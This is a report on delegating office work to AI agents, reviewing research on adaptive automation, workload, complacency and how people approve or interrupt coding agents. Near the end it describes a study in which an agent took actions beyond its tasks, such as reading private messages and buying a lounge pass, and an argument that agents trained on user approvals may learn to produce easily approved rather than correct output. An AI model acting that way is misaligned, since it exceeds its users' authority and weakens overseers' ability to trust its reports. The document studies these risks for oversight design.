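People who could ask for help by pressing the space bar reported a significantly higher workload, and did significantly worse on the fuel task, than people who got the same switches without asking. Bailey and colleagues think that deciding when to get help was an extra task, because participants had to keep judging their own performance. Most of them used the help sparingly, and the joystick task was automatic for only about 7 percent of the time, or about 19 ten-second spells in 45 minutes. Those who asked for help more often also did worse on the joystick task, but perhaps only because people who were struggling asked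 for more help.

Workload was significantly lower in the experiment where brain signals triggered the switch than in the one where people pressed the space bar, but performance did not differ significantly. The published version, *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* (2006), also reports that people using the brain-based system were more aware of the instrument readings.

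The brain signals probably contributed little to this success. In the first experiment, people whose own signals controlled the switches did not differ significantly in workload or performance from people with copied switches. All three groups without a space bar rated their workload at about 60. The lower workload seems to have come from not having to decide when to switch, so a much simpler trigger might have achieved it too. The lack of a significant difference also weakens the case for precise timing, which Prinzel and colleagues had supported by finding that people tracked better with switches timed by their own brain signals than with copied ones.

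The ten-second limit was hard on the people using the space bar because they soon had to decide again, whereas a clerk who hands over drafting for a whole afternoon decides only once.

Another experiment, which used slower work, had different results. In it, 36 people trained for three hours on a simulated industrial process and then ran it for four hours, with and without loud noise. The level of automation changed in response to particular events for one group and in response to their own performance for another, while the third group changed it themselves. No arrangement was clearly best for performance. People who controlled the automation themselves managed the process more actively and felt more confident. Those whose performance triggered the changes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the other two groups, perhaps because each change reminded them that they were being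 measured.

A related experiment with 60 participants compared leaving people free to choose the level of automation, prompting them to choose, and requiring them to choose. Participants chose more automation when it was noisy, so strain doesn't always stop people from getting help, which William Rouse feared it would. Requiring a choice had slight advantages over the other two approaches. An office could require one by having the clerk decide at nine each morning who will draft that day's letters.

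### Consent and imposed switching in the cockpit

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, compared switching tasks only with the pilot's consent to letting the system switch them on its own. Twenty-four US Army aviators, with an average of about 2,600 flight hours, each did four ten-minute sessions of a simulation with four simultaneous tasks: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, tracking a target and managing fuel. A computer model estimated the pilot's workload from what was happening in the tasks. When the estimate crossed a limit, the system chose a task to automate or give back to the pilot.

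In the voluntary sessions, an on-screen switch changed colour to suggest the change, and the pilot decided whether to make it. In the forced sessions, the system made the change and the pilot could not override it. The researchers also varied how much pilots could see. In the transparent sessions, an extra panel showed the workload estimate and the limits, and let pilots adjust some of the system's rules. The opaque sessions did not have this panel.

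| Average score, out of 100 | Opaque, voluntary | Opaque, forced | Transparent, voluntary | Transparent, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 85 | 70 | 82 | 57 |
| Perception | 51 | 62 | 60 | 66 |
| Foreseeing what comes next | 36 | 21 | 54 | 72 |
| Radio task | 62 | 48 | 77 | 41 |
| Self-rated workload | 62 | 61 | 60 | 62 |

Pilots understood the situation better and answered radio calls better when tasks were automated only with their consent. One of the comprehension questions was which tasks had been automated in the last round, which is easier to remember for someone who made the switches. This narrows the result, but it is still relevant to an office, because a clerk who doesn't know who is handling the letters is likely to duplicate one. However, perception scores, which covered details such as which lights were on, were significantly lower when consent was required.

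Vogl and colleagues conclude that consent also preserved trust. Their evidence came mainly from eye tracking, which showed that pilots spent less time watching automated tasks, especially the fuel task, when switching was voluntary. The pilots' questionnaire answers about trust did not differ significantly between voluntary and forced switching. The researchers had set the automation to score only about 80 percent on the fuel task, roughly as well as a novice, so pilots who watched it less may have been trusting it too much.

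The other main conclusion is that the transparent display raised workload, so pilots should normally fly without it and call it up on demand or in training. The same laboratory's 2024 review had recommended transparency. There are several reasons to doubt that this conclusion applies to a clerk and an agent.

The evidence is weaker than the conclusion. The pilots did not report a higher workload with the panel. The finding depends on a combination of ten measures, and only two of them differed significantly on their own: the score for watching the lights and a measure of how efficiently pilots handled several tasks at once. According to the published averages, both were better with the panel. Pilots were also better on average at foreseeing what came next with the panel, although the paper's text states the opposite.

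Even if the panel did raise workload, the pilots had to read it while warning lights timed out after five seconds. A clerk can finish a phone call before reading why the agent proposes returning a case. Clerks also need different information. The panel showed why the system proposed a switch, but a clerk who takes over an investigation mainly needs to know what the agent has already found.

### Deciding in advance with a playbook

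Commands and consent both require someone's attention at the moment of the switch. A delegation interface lets the person make much of the decision earlier. Miller and Parasuraman, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, propose that people delegate to automation roughly as they do to other people, in as much or as little detail as they like. This requires the person and the automation to share a model of the job, broken down into tasks and subtasks.

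One design is based on a sports team's playbook. *Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014) uses the example of a "Hail Mary" in American football, where players run far down the field and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. From the name of the play, the players know the goal and roughly how to reach it, and they work out the rest. The captain can also specify who runs where, which takes longer, or go through the whole plan with them, which takes longer still.

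*Delegation Architectures*, an earlier paper by Miller, describes a prototype for planning missions with unmanned combat aircraft. The planner picks a play such as "Airfield Denial" and adds a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The play's basic steps (flying in, attacking and flying out) are built into the software, so it can complete the plan from as few as five selections. It can also report that a plan won't work, for instance because the target is too far away for the fuel on board. A planner who wants more control can specify the details step by step.

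The paper distinguishes five ways to delegate, which people can combine. The examples apply them to the 20 missing boxes of paper.

| What the person provides | Example |
|---|---|
| A goal | Find out what happened to the 20 boxes |
| A plan | Check the back-order notices, then the warehouse log, then draft a letter |
| Something to avoid | Do not contact the supplier |
| Something to include | Attach the delivery note to the draft |
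| Priorities | Staying on good terms with this supplier matters more than recovering £280 |

The clerk can also use a play to authorise switches in advance. On a quiet morning, the clerk could set up a "backlog" play in which the agent takes over drafting when more than 24 letters are waiting, gives it back when fewer than 16 are, and never sends anything. The software would then switch without asking, but under a rule the clerk had chosen. While busy, the clerk would not have to decide whether to switch, and would have less reason to be surprised by a switch.

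*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments that tested the idea. Participants played capture the flag with up to eight simulated robots, which they directed with plays, point by point, or both ways. The flexible interface improved performance. But capture the flag has clear rules and a small set of useful plays, and office work often has neither.

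A playbook's main weakness is what it leaves out. Miller points out that a captain never has to tell the players not to shoot their opponents. People share many such assumptions that a machine may lack. An agent told to clear the backlog may write to a supplier without phoning first, which the company never does with that supplier. Software can check a play against background rules before it starts and warn the person about any conflict, but only if someone has written the rules down.

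### When nobody can answer in time

Some situations leave no time for a command or consent. Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan argue that a machine should be able to take authority when a person can't respond in time. The 1995 crash near Cali, in which the pilots left the speed brake extended while trying to climb, shows why this can matter.

The reasoning can be written as a comparison of two expected losses. Let a be the chance that the danger is real, r the chance that the person answers in time, L the loss if the danger is real and nobody acts, and W the loss if the machine steps in needlessly. If people who answer in time always answer correctly, the machine should act alone when:

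(1 − a)W < a(1 − r)L

Suppose a payment is due to leave in ten minutes, and the agent finds that the supplier's bank details changed this morning. There is a 10 percent chance of fraud. Sending a fraudulent payment would waste 1,200 minutes, and holding a genuine one would waste 15. Suppose also that the clerk answers messages within ten minutes only 20 percent of the time. If the agent asks the clerk and lets the payment leave when no answer comes, the expected loss is 96 minutes, compared with 13.5 if it holds the payment. Asking and waiting is better only if the clerk answers within ten minutes at least 89 percent of the time.

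The agent can hold the payment and ask at the same time, because the clerk can release it later. Authority to stop an action is therefore much easier to justify than authority to take an irreversible one. An agent that could get a discount by paying an invoice before noon is also short of time, but losing the discount costs little, while a wrong payment may be hard to recover.

Vogl and colleagues would reserve forced takeovers for emergencies, such as an imminent collision or a loss of control, and say the system should explain why it took over and give the pilot a fast way to take control back. Miller assumes that a supervisor is responsible for the outcome and has the corresponding authority, but a clerk at lunch has no such authority over a payment that the agent holds. The company should therefore approve the rule beforehand and decide who is responsible for its mistakes.

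### How people supervise a coding agent

Claude Code uses the consent arrangement by default, asking for approval before it writes any file or runs any command (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). Users can turn these requests off, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how their use of this option changes with experience.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
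|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Experienced users were more likely to let the agent act without asking, but also more likely to stop it partway through a turn (the time from when the agent starts working until it stops, with a median of about 45 seconds). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

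That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users catch more mistakes. Users who approve every step can refuse a bad one, so they have little need to interrupt. Once they stop approving each step, they can only stop the agent by interrupting it, so interruptions would probably rise even if they were paying less attention. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

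In 32 percent of interruptions, users were correcting the agent or giving it missing technical information, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had already got enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves, so some interruptions are a way of taking work back and don't mean that anything went wrong.

The agent also gives up authority when it stops to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. But its questions are a poor substitute for permission, since only 11 percent of its stops were to get approval before acting, while 35 percent were to offer a choice between approaches.

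People may supervise agents least on the most complex tasks. Anthropic also examined individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, but in 67 percent on highly complex ones. One likely reason is that approving every step is impractical when there are hundreds. Only 0.8 percent of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A Claude model classified the actions to produce these figures, and Anthropic could not see whether anyone checked the work later.

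If irreversible actions are this rare, a company can require consent for them without interrupting people often. Turning off all approvals gives the agent the same authority to delete a folder as to read one. Anthropic's auto mode is a compromise in which a separate program checks each action before it runs for destructive effects, such as deleting many files at once. The user no longer has to approve routine steps, but depends on that program to catch the dangerous ones. Sending a letter that accepts a £280 charge deletes nothing, so an accounts department would need its own rule to make the agent ask first.

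## What delegation does to workload

In the earlier example, handing a difficult mismatch to the agent saves the clerk about 28 minutes out of 60. But workload can rise even when the work takes less time. An hour of investigating by hand includes easy stretches, such as looking for a delivery note or copying a number. When the agent does these parts, the clerk has to make one judgement after another about whether its explanations are right, and may be more tired at the end.

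### Measuring workload

The easiest way to measure workload is to ask people to rate it. The most common rating scale, the NASA Task Load Index, covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed.

A secondary task measures how much mental capacity the main task leaves free. In the air traffic experiment by Kaber and colleagues, the students' secondary task was to watch a gauge. In a standard version used in driving research, drivers respond as fast as they can to a light, sound or vibration that comes every three to five seconds. Slow responses suggest that driving takes up most of the driver's attention.

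Body signals are the third kind of measure. As workload rises, the heart tends to beat faster and more evenly, and the pupils widen. Researchers can record these signals without interrupting the person working.

The three kinds of measure often disagree. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, warn that slow responses on a secondary task can come from too little work as well as too much, and advise researchers to compare them with ratings or body signals. An accounts department doesn't need to measure body signals. It could ask the clerk for a rating at the end of each morning and record how long routine messages waited for a reply, since answering them serves as a rough secondary task.

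### Overload and underload

When work demands more than people can handle, they drop part of it. An overloaded clerk answers late, skips a check or accepts the first explanation that sounds right.

Too little work also harms performance, because attention drifts. Vasta and Biondi describe a theory that people regulate their own workload. For example, a driver turns off the radio before a difficult manoeuvre and picks up a phone at a red light. By the same reasoning, a clerk who only watches an agent match invoice lines will soon start doing something else and may miss an error. A company should therefore aim for a moderate workload, not the lowest possible one.

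### The work that delegation adds

Delegation removes the steps that the agent performs, but it adds five kinds of work.

| Added work | Example in the invoice job | What increases it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing | Explaining that one supplier rounds up its quantities | Knowledge that isn't in the files |
| Waiting | The agent takes 20 minutes to investigate | Gaps too short for other work |
| Checking | Comparing the agent's explanation with the delivery note | Long explanations |
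| Repairing | Redoing a wrong investigation | Finding the error late |
| Switching | Recalling where a case stood | More agents and more questions |

The earlier formula includes time spent instructing, checking and repairing, but not waiting or switching between tasks. If the clerk does nothing else during the 20-minute wait, the saving falls from 28 minutes to eight. If the clerk does other work in the meantime, switching back takes time. Suppose the clerk returns to each mismatch twice, once to answer a question and once to check the result, and takes three minutes each time to recall the case. The saving is then 22 minutes.

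The added work can also come when people are already busy. Earl Wiener, who studied airline cockpits in the 1980s, used the term "clumsy automation" for equipment that reduces work in quiet periods and adds to it in busy ones. An agent would fit this description if it matched invoices without trouble all month, then produced 60 explanations of mismatches two days before the accounts close. If each explanation is 500 words long, a clerk who reads 250 words a minute needs two hours to read them all, and more time to check them.

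### Experiments on adaptive help

In the 1997 air traffic study mentioned earlier, Brian Hilburn and colleagues estimated controllers' workload from body signals, including pupil size. Workload rose less from light to heavy traffic when the conflict program came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always on or always off.

More help overall can't explain why workload rose less with adaptive help, because controllers had the program for longer when it was always on. But workload may have risen less because it started higher in the quiet period, so the smaller rise doesn't show that the peak was lower. The study is good evidence that adaptive help can even out workload, but weaker evidence that it makes the busiest moments easier.

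Kaber and Endsley (2004) separately varied how much the automation does when it is on and how much of the time it is on, two choices that designers often make together. In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, participants did a main control task and also monitored a gauge. Automation at a low, intermediate or high level helped with the main task 20, 40 or 60 percent of the time, and participants did it by hand the rest of the time. The researchers compared these combinations with fully manual and fully automatic control.

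The level of automation mostly affected the main task. People performed best with low-level automation. Intermediate levels gave them better situation awareness, but this did not improve their performance or reduce their workload. The share of time the automation was on mainly affected how demanding people found the main task and how well they monitored the gauge, which they did better when the automation was on for longer. The two benefits did not simply add up, because low-level automation did not work best when it was on for the largest share of time.

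In the invoice job, this suggests that a clerk who needs capacity for phone calls gains more from handing over line matching for a whole morning than from giving the agent more authority for short periods. The experiment is only indirect evidence for adaptive automation, because the switches followed a schedule rather than the person's needs.

### Two meta-analyses with different answers

Two reviews from 2025 pool much more evidence. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual work. Vasta and Biondi compared manual driving with partly automated driving, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Both reviews used standardised effect sizes, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

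| | Johnson | Vasta and Biondi |
|---|---|---|
| Studies pooled | 35 | 41, with 1,482 participants |
| Reduction in workload | About 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 95% confidence interval | About 0.25 to 0.75 | −0.08 to 0.15 |

An effect of 0.50 would mean that the average person with adaptive automation reported a lower workload than about 69 percent of people without it. Johnson also reports gains of about 0.35 in task performance and 0.30 in safety, which covers noticing critical events and recovering from failures.

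Johnson's review supports the view that people usually find work less demanding with adaptive automation, but not a particular size of effect. The confidence intervals for workload, performance and safety all extend exactly 0.25 either side of the estimate, which would be a surprising coincidence if they came from different sets of studies. Johnson promises statistics in the method section on how much the studies disagreed, but the results include none. The paper doesn't list the 35 studies, and its references omit two that it cites as evidence on workload. It also combines comparisons with fixed automation and comparisons with manual work, so some of the benefit may come from having any automation at all.

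Vasta and Biondi report their methods and results much more fully. Their workload estimate draws on 26 groups of participants, half of them studied on real roads, and its narrow interval makes a large average reduction unlikely. They found signs of publication bias, in which studies with no significant difference are less likely to be published. This bias usually exaggerates differences, so it is no reason to think the review missed a large one.

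The average hides some variation. Drivers rated their workload clearly lower with automation in the five studies that gave them another task both with and without automation (effect size 0.58), but not in the twelve that didn't (0.06). Secondary-task measures showed slightly higher workload with automation, though this may reflect boredom. Drivers also looked away from the road more when the automation was on, a medium-sized effect (0.51).

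The two reviews cover different kinds of delegation, so they don't necessarily conflict. A driver who has to watch the road in a partly automated car has handed over the steering but kept most of the mental work. In many of the studies on adaptive automation, people could stop doing a subtask and turn to another. An agent that the clerk has to watch step by step is more like the partly automated car. An agent that works alone and returns a result for checking should free more capacity, provided the clerk has something useful to do with it.

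### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of machines that one person can supervise. Jacob Crandall and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, estimated it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work alone, and interaction time (IT) is how long it then needs the person. The upper limit is:

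NT / IT + 1

Suppose each agent works alone for 20 minutes, and the clerk then spends five minutes checking its work. While one agent is working, the clerk can check the work of four others, so the clerk can keep up with at most five agents. If checking takes ten minutes, the limit is three.

A clerk whose agents each work alone for 20 minutes and then need five minutes of attention can supervise at most five, and is then busy every minute. A clerk who wants to keep half of each 25-minute cycle for phone calls and disputes can supervise only two. Agents that work alone for longer don't always raise the limit, because they may produce more to check. If both times double, to 40 and ten minutes, the limit is still five.

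The formula also assumes that agents finish one after another at regular intervals. In practice, three may finish together, so two have to wait, and later none may need the clerk. The table shows the effect of this variation, using a standard queueing model with exponentially distributed times that average 20 minutes for working and five minutes for checking.

| Agents | Share of the clerk's time | Results per hour | Average wait for the clerk |
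|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.4 | 0 min |
| 3 | 55% | 6.6 | 2.3 min |
| 5 | 80% | 9.6 | 6.2 min |
| 7 | 94% | 11.2 | 12.3 min |

If times were perfectly regular, five agents would produce 12 results an hour and never wait for the clerk. With irregular times they produce 9.6, although the clerk is free a fifth of the time. Adding two agents gains only 1.6 results an hour, doubles the wait and leaves the clerk almost no free time. The model omits the time the clerk needs to recall each case. If this adds two minutes to every interaction, the basic formula gives a limit of three agents instead of five.

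Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, found that including the time drones wait for an operator's attention lowered the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67 percent. The main cause was that operators lost track of the situation and did not realise a drone needed them. Office software can reduce this delay by notifying a clerk, but each notification is another interruption.

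### Supervising agents at Anthropic

Anthropic is an extreme case. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, the researchers added up the time of all agents in sessions that employees had started, including helper agents running in parallel. They left out pauses longer than 30 minutes and assumed that each employee worked 40 hours a week. The ratio therefore measures the agents' activity, not how much useful work they did.

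The agents produce far more text than people can read. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the weekly figures by department, with reading time estimated from the length of the output, assuming 250 words a minute.

| Department | Hours to read one person's agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
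| Engineering and research | 424 |

For non-technical staff as a whole, reading all the agent output would take about half the working week. Few people need to read it all, since it may include drafts and intermediate steps. But in finance the reading would take more than a full week, so a clerk with that much output would have to choose what to check. That choice would be easier if the agent gave only its conclusion and the supporting documents.

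Agents in interactive sessions spent about 80 percent of the time waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is the bottleneck, but the figure alone doesn't show that people are overloaded. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, according to earlier data from Anthropic. If someone takes three minutes to read the result and reply, even a single agent will spend 80 percent of its time waiting. Hochstein also points out that Wilmers and colleagues don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs much less than an idle employee, so a company has little reason to hurry people just to shorten its agents' waits.

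How employees used Claude is better evidence of added work. The share of sessions devoted to "meta-work" rose from 10 to 22 percent. Meta-work includes writing reusable instructions, planning and reviewing other agents' work, and building tools to monitor them. The estimate comes from a program that classified a sample of 2,000 one-line summaries, and it measures the share of sessions, not of the working day. The median employee's time in meetings also rose by 20 percent, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), though the company's growth explains part of this.

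One engineer complained that agents presented trivial and serious problems as equally urgent. A company can reduce this burden by ranking the agents' questions according to how much loss an answer would prevent. A question about a suspicious payment, where a mistake could waste 1,200 minutes, should come before a question about a folder, where a mistake could waste five, even if the folder question arrived first.

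Anthropic is an unusual employer because it makes the agents, its staff feel pressure to use them for everything, and it tripled in size within a year. It has not released the raw data, and none of these figures measures mental workload directly. The company has hired a smaller share of junior technical staff, which may threaten future skills. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, and interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. This suggests such reorganisation isn't unique to Anthropic, but the companies are all its customers, and interviews measure poorly how much attention agents take up.

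### "AI brain fry"

In *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026), Bedard, Kropp and colleagues surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers about mental strain for the Harvard Business Review. They defined "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Participants described a "buzzing" feeling, mental fog, slower decisions and headaches. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14 percent of those who used AI said they had experienced it. ITPro reports rates of 26 percent in marketing, 18 percent in software development and about 9 percent among managers and leaders.

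Delegating tasks to AI adds the work of overseeing it, which seems to be more tiring than using AI to get rid of routine work. Particle.news' *Harvard Study Finds 'AI Brain Fry' Affecting 14% of Heavy AI Users* reports that people who did a lot of oversight put in 14 percent more mental effort and had 12 percent more mental fatigue and 19 percent more information overload. When AI replaced repetitive tasks, workers had lower burnout scores but no less mental fatigue.

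The survey can't show that oversight caused the fatigue, because people who supervise several agents may have harder jobs to begin with or may tend to take on too much. Since "ever" includes people who felt it only once, the 14 percent isn't an estimate of how many workers are regularly exhausted. Self-rated productivity rose with up to three AI tools and fell beyond that, but three tools aren't the same as three agents, and the result doesn't establish a safe number of either.

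*AI reshapes jobs while increasing mental demands* (Malinga, 2026) describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of 11,749 white-collar workers in 14 countries, in which AI improved people's experience of work but made their jobs more mentally demanding. Several of the "brain fry" researchers also work for Boston Consulting Group, so the two surveys are not fully independent. Asking the clerk only about job satisfaction could miss an increase in mental demands. A more direct test would be to vary the number of agents from week to week, in random order, and compare the clerk's workload ratings, reply times and errors.

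## Noticing when a delegated subtask goes wrong

Whether handing over an investigation is worthwhile depends heavily on what share of the agent's bad explanations the clerk catches. In the earlier example, a drop from 90 to 50 percent eliminated most of the time saved. A clerk may start near 90 percent and gradually fall towards 50 over a few weeks, even though the agent and the invoices haven't changed.

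### How a supervisor stops noticing

People start to check an agent's work less carefully when their checks find nothing. Suppose the agent gets 2 percent of its line matches wrong. A clerk who repeats 50 of them by hand has a 36 percent chance of finding no errors, and may then conclude that the time is better spent on the phone. The clerk then checks fewer matches, or glances at each one without comparing the numbers.

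The clerk probably also remembers less about each case after reading the agent's explanation than after finding the delivery note and choosing between explanations themselves.

Errors then go unnoticed for longer. The chance of catching any one error is the share of results the clerk checks multiplied by the chance that a check catches the error. If the clerk checks everything and catches 90 percent of errors, the first error caught is, on average, about the first one made. If the clerk checks a quarter of the results and catches 60 percent of the errors in them, the first error caught is about the seventh one made. The clerk then has to work out when the problem began and which earlier results it affected, while remembering little about them.

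Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it by having people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program built on specialists' rules. When the system failed, people took longer to decide, and the slowdown was associated with low situation awareness. People who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working on the task to passively receiving answers. They measured how quickly people decided after a failure, so their experiment is better evidence of slow recovery than of missed errors.

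### How many failures people miss

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, measured missed errors directly. Twenty-four adults did three flight-like tasks at once. They kept a marker on target by hand, managed the fuel by hand, and monitored software that watched four gauges and corrected the faults it detected. There were 16 faults every ten minutes. The participants knew that the software missed some of them, and had ten seconds to press a key when they saw one it had missed.

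For one group, the software caught the same number of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 or nine. For the other group, it alternated between 14 and nine. People in the second group soon noticed more than 80 percent of the faults the software missed, while the first group's rate stayed low. Within the first group, it made no significant difference whether the software caught 14 faults or nine. The software's consistency seems to have dulled people's attention more than its accuracy did.

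*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of US Navy research papers, reports that people noticed over 75 percent of faults when they watched the gauges themselves. When software watched the gauges, they noticed only about 32 percent of the faults it missed. The drop appeared after about 20 minutes. The rate fell less for eight experienced pilots, from about 70 percent to 55 percent.

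Handing over the gauges can still make sense despite these figures, because an inattentive supervisor does little harm when the automation is very good. If the software catches 14 of 16 faults and the person notices 32 percent of the rest, the pair catch 14.6, compared with about 12 for a person alone. An inattentive supervisor does a lot of harm when the automation is mediocre but steady. If the software catches only nine faults, the pair catch 11.2, fewer than a person alone.

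In their study of complacency, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) also found that people noticed failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task. That may explain a contrary result in a 1989 report from the US Federal Aviation Administration, in which people watching simulated air traffic noticed problems about as well with an imperfect computer aid as without one. If so, companies that hand over line matching to free a clerk for phone calls face a trade-off, because the calls cause the clerk to miss errors in the matching.

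Telling people to be careful is unlikely to fix this. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that experts become complacent too and that simple practice doesn't cure it. The review also found that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, in which people follow wrong advice or overlook a problem because the automated aid didn't mention it.

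### Does more automation make failures worse?

A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. It used rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1, where +1 means that the outcome always rose with the degree of automation.

| Outcome | Correlation with degree of automation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | −0.34 | 9 |
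| Self-rated workload | −0.24 | 12 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |

More automation improved performance while the automation worked and worsened it after the automation failed. The pattern was strongest in six experiments where the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. In those experiments, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. In the invoice job, the equivalent change is from explaining a mismatch to deciding what to pay.

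The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of those six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Five experiments found a loss of situation awareness, four found no effect and two found a gain.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning challenged the whole pattern in 2019. They found no such trade-off among professional operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear control room, and doubted that results from simple laboratory tasks apply to complex work. The meta-analysis team replied that the experiment did not properly test the effect.

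The critics have a point about the evidence, because most of the pooled experiments used students. Three used specialists in realistic simulations, and one of these, with air traffic controllers, found no effect on routine performance or recovery. A company can sensibly expect the trade-off and test for it, but nobody has established how large it is for experienced people doing their own jobs.

### Giving the task back for ten minutes

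*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) provides the most direct evidence for a planned hand-back. Participants did the same three tasks for three half-hour sessions, with software monitoring the gauges. One group took the gauges back for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then returned them to the software. In a second group, people did so only if they had been noticing too few failures. A third group left the gauges with the software throughout.

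Morrison's collection includes an early account of the experiment, with 18 participants who were not pilots.

| Period | Groups with a hand-back | Group without |
|---|---|---|
| First 40 minutes | About 35% of failures noticed | About 35% |
| Next 10 minutes | People watch the gauges themselves | Software continues |
| Following 10 minutes | About 60% | About 30% |

The benefit faded over the rest of the experiment, which lasted another half hour. Experienced pilots also noticed more failures after a hand-back.

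Having everyone take the gauges back worked about as well as having only those who had noticed fewer than 57 percent of failures do so. The average was about 35 percent, so most people in the second group probably fell below the cutoff and took the gauges back too. In a follow-up, some participants could refuse the hand-back. Early results showed a similar benefit, and no version was clearly better than the others.

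Ten minutes of manual work nearly doubled the number of failures people noticed, a large gain for so little time. But the experiment was small, and no group had a different interruption, such as a rest or a reminder. The hand-back may have worked because people practised spotting faults, or only because it interrupted what they were doing.

The timing won't carry over to an office either. The gauges showed a fault about every 40 seconds, so people had plenty to find in ten minutes. A clerk who matches invoice lines for ten minutes may not come across any errors. A morning of matching would be a better trial, and it would also remind the clerk what ordinary invoices look like.

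### Approving every step

Many agents rely on a different safeguard, asking the user to approve each action. Claude Code users approve 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's account of its auto mode. The figure is hard to interpret alone, because users may be approving requests without reading them, or the agent may mostly ask to do sensible things.

An experiment can separate the two, because the researcher knows which requests people should refuse. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the tasks required, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed some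 actions and referred the rest to the participants. A third group first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| | Asked every time | Model decides when to ask | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Excessive actions stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
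| Time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People did not become more selective when they received fewer requests. The rules also settled much less than they could have, because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved most of the requests that came up. A playbook spares people from deciding under pressure only if its rules settle the decision in advance.

Some of the approvals may have been deliberate. In the group that was asked every time, 88 percent of people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action lowers the group's approval rate from 40 to 32 percent. Yan also added people to the third group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison with that group is less reliable.

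Developers, who know more about what an agent can damage, report similar habits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Sixty-one percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67 percent of the others. The difference was not significant. An agent may read a secret file or call an outside service without leaving a trace in the code, so even a careful code review can miss it.

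Knowing about the risks of agents didn't seem to make developers review their work more closely. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may hear of more problems and also approve more. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how much time and energy they have left.

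### The dispute over step-by-step approval

Anthropic argues in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that constant requests wear people down ("oversight degrades the overseer"), but blame the way companies design agents.

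According to one argument, users have to do their own work while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so users fall back on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation. The more they rely on the agent, the less they practise the judgement that oversight needs. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, agents may learn to produce output that is easy to approve, whether or not it is right.

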